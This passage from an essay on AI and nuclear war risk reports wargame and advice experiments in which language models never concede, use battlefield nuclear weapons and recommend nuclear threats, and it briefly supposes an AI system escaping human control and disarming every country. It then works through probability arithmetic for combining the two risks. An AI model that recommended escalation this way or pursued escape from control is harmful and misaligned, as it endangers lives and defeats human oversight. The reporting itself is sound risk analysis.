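| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

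The result for all-out war is less alarming than it looks. Only three of the models' turns ended at that level, and two of those were GPT-5.2's. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, but a random accident in the simulation replaced its move with a more aggressive one. One of its choices, though, was already an expanded nuclear campaign. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents could only make a crisis worse, and occurred only after a game had reached the nuclear levels. Real accidents can also delay or prevent an attack.

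The accident rule doesn't explain the frequent use of battlefield weapons. Other features of the game might explain it, since every game produced a winner and nobody died. The differences between models are also uncertain because there were only 21 games.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with far more data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, producing 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

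Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear attacks most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Choosing at random among the five options would have given a nuclear answer 40% of the time, so the models avoided nuclear options to some extent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

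A model gave the same recommendation all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A leader might therefore get different advice by asking again a minute later. The researchers say that the scenarios have no correct answers, so a higher rate of nuclear threats doesn't prove that a model's advice is worse.

Neither experiment can give a yearly probability, because neither shows how often leaders would rely on AI advice in a crisis or how much it would change their decisions. Suppose a dangerous crisis has a 2% chance of starting each year and a 10% chance of ending in nuclear use, as in the lower end of Hellman's calculation. The yearly chance of nuclear use is then 0.2%. If leaders relied on AI advice in half of those crises, and the advice raised the chance of nuclear use from 10% to 15%, the yearly chance would rise to 0.25%. Developers have also released stronger models since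 the experiments were run.

### Effects in the other direction

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. A system better at recognising false alarms could stop some before they reached a president. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also sees possible benefits in maintenance and operational planning, though some of the risks are inherent in machine learning.

An AI warning system has to learn mostly from peacetime data, with many examples of false alarms and none of a real nuclear attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false Soviet alarm in 1983 partly on instinct, and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says no one knows whether an AI system would have done the same.

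Verification may be more promising. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove how the chips were being used. A government that could check that its rival wasn't training a forbidden system would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres. Both sides would first have to trust the chips, so the paper proposes designing them jointly, monitoring the factories and testing chips at random. If someone tampered with 1,000 chips, testing one chip in every thousand would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of them.

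A large nuclear war might reduce the risk of AI catastrophe by destroying the chip factories, power stations and companies that AI development depends on. But a single nuclear attack might instead increase the risk by convincing governments that they need military AI more urgently. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, a war in the 2040s would come too late to prevent it.

Powerful AI could also end the rivalry that makes nuclear war possible. A country with sole control of superintelligence, or an AI system that had escaped human control, might be able to disarm every other country. Either outcome could be bad, but today's yearly chance of nuclear war would no longer apply. Nuclear forecasts for the second half of the century therefore depend partly on what happens with AI.

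Uncertainty about whether powerful AI would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war is still a reason to expect a higher risk on average. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests, as a rough starting point, that powerful AI might be equally likely to cut the risk tenfold or raise it tenfold. That would change the nuclear experts' estimate of 0.24% a year to either 0.024% or 2.4%. The average of the two is 1.2%, five times the original estimate, because a low risk has much less room to fall than to rise.

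### Why the two probabilities don't simply add up

Someone who wants to know the chance of at least one of the two disasters has to subtract the overlap:

P(at least one) = P(nuclear) + P(AI) − P(both)

Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 5%, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 4%, and nuclear wars caused by AI account for one percentage point of each. If there is no other overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 8%, not 9%.

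Adding the two probabilities also overstates the combined risk when each estimate ignores the other risk. Suppose each disaster has a 1% chance of happening every year for 50 years, independently of the other. Each then has a 39.5% chance over the whole period, and the sum is 79%. But the chance of getting through all 50 years without either is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of at least one is only 63%. When the yearly chances are 0.1%, the error is small, with a sum of 9.8% and a correct total of 9.5%.

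If either disaster would make the other impossible, the two are competing risks. In the 1% example, each disaster would have about a 32% chance of coming first. Removing the AI risk would lower the total risk by only 24 percentage points, from 63% to 39%, because nuclear war would happen in some of the cases where AI catastrophe would otherwise have come first. Estimates of the benefit of preventing one disaster are therefore too high if they ignore the other.

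Two published forecasts can be added if the outcomes they measure can't both happen. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the tournament's probabilities of extinction from nuclear weapons and from AI can be added, unless forecasters counted an AI-caused nuclear war under both. The superforecasters' medians add up to about 0.45% by 2100. Samotsvety's 25% for an AI takeover, however, is conditional on no other catastrophe happening first. If a nuclear catastrophe would prevent the takeover, combining that 25% with the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear catastrophe gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.96, or 28%, rather than the 29% from simple addition.

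### What evidence there is about both together

No study appears to have estimated the probability that both disasters happen, or the probability of nuclear war if advanced AI arrived by a given date. The 2022 tournament asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, but they revised only their AI forecasts.

The closest evidence comes from a policy question in the 2024 nuclear survey. Williams and colleagues asked about an agreement between the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and stop using high-risk models there. The answers can't show how much of the nuclear risk the experts attributed to AI, because the agreement would leave out the other four nuclear-armed states and wouldn't stop anyone from using AI to find submarines or from attacking a rival's data centres.

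A commenter on *Nuclear weapons problem profile* tentatively guessed that AI might account for most of the risk of nuclear war over the next 30 years or so, but admitted having little basis for a number. If so, AI would at least double the risk. Nobody seems to have asked a larger group the same question.

There is also little evidence on whether the same people are pessimistic about both risks. In the tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for both catastrophes. Combining all the participants would therefore probably produce a positive correlation, even if there were none within either group. A better test would use the individual forecasts to measure the correlation within each group, but nobody seems to have published one.

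Such a correlation would matter only if the pessimists had a reason that applied to both risks. Suppose one forecaster gives each disaster a 1% chance because governments usually control dangerous technologies, and another gives each a 10% chance because governments usually fail to. Both treat the two disasters as independent. Someone who thinks the forecasters are equally likely to be right should give each disaster a 5.5% chance. The chance of both disasters is then the average of 0.01% and 1%, or about 0.5%. If the disasters were independent at 5.5% each, it would be about 0.3%. Learning that one disaster had happened would suggest that the pessimist was right about governments, which would make the other more likely. But if the pessimist simply gives high numbers for everything, the same forecasts are no evidence about whether the risks are connected.
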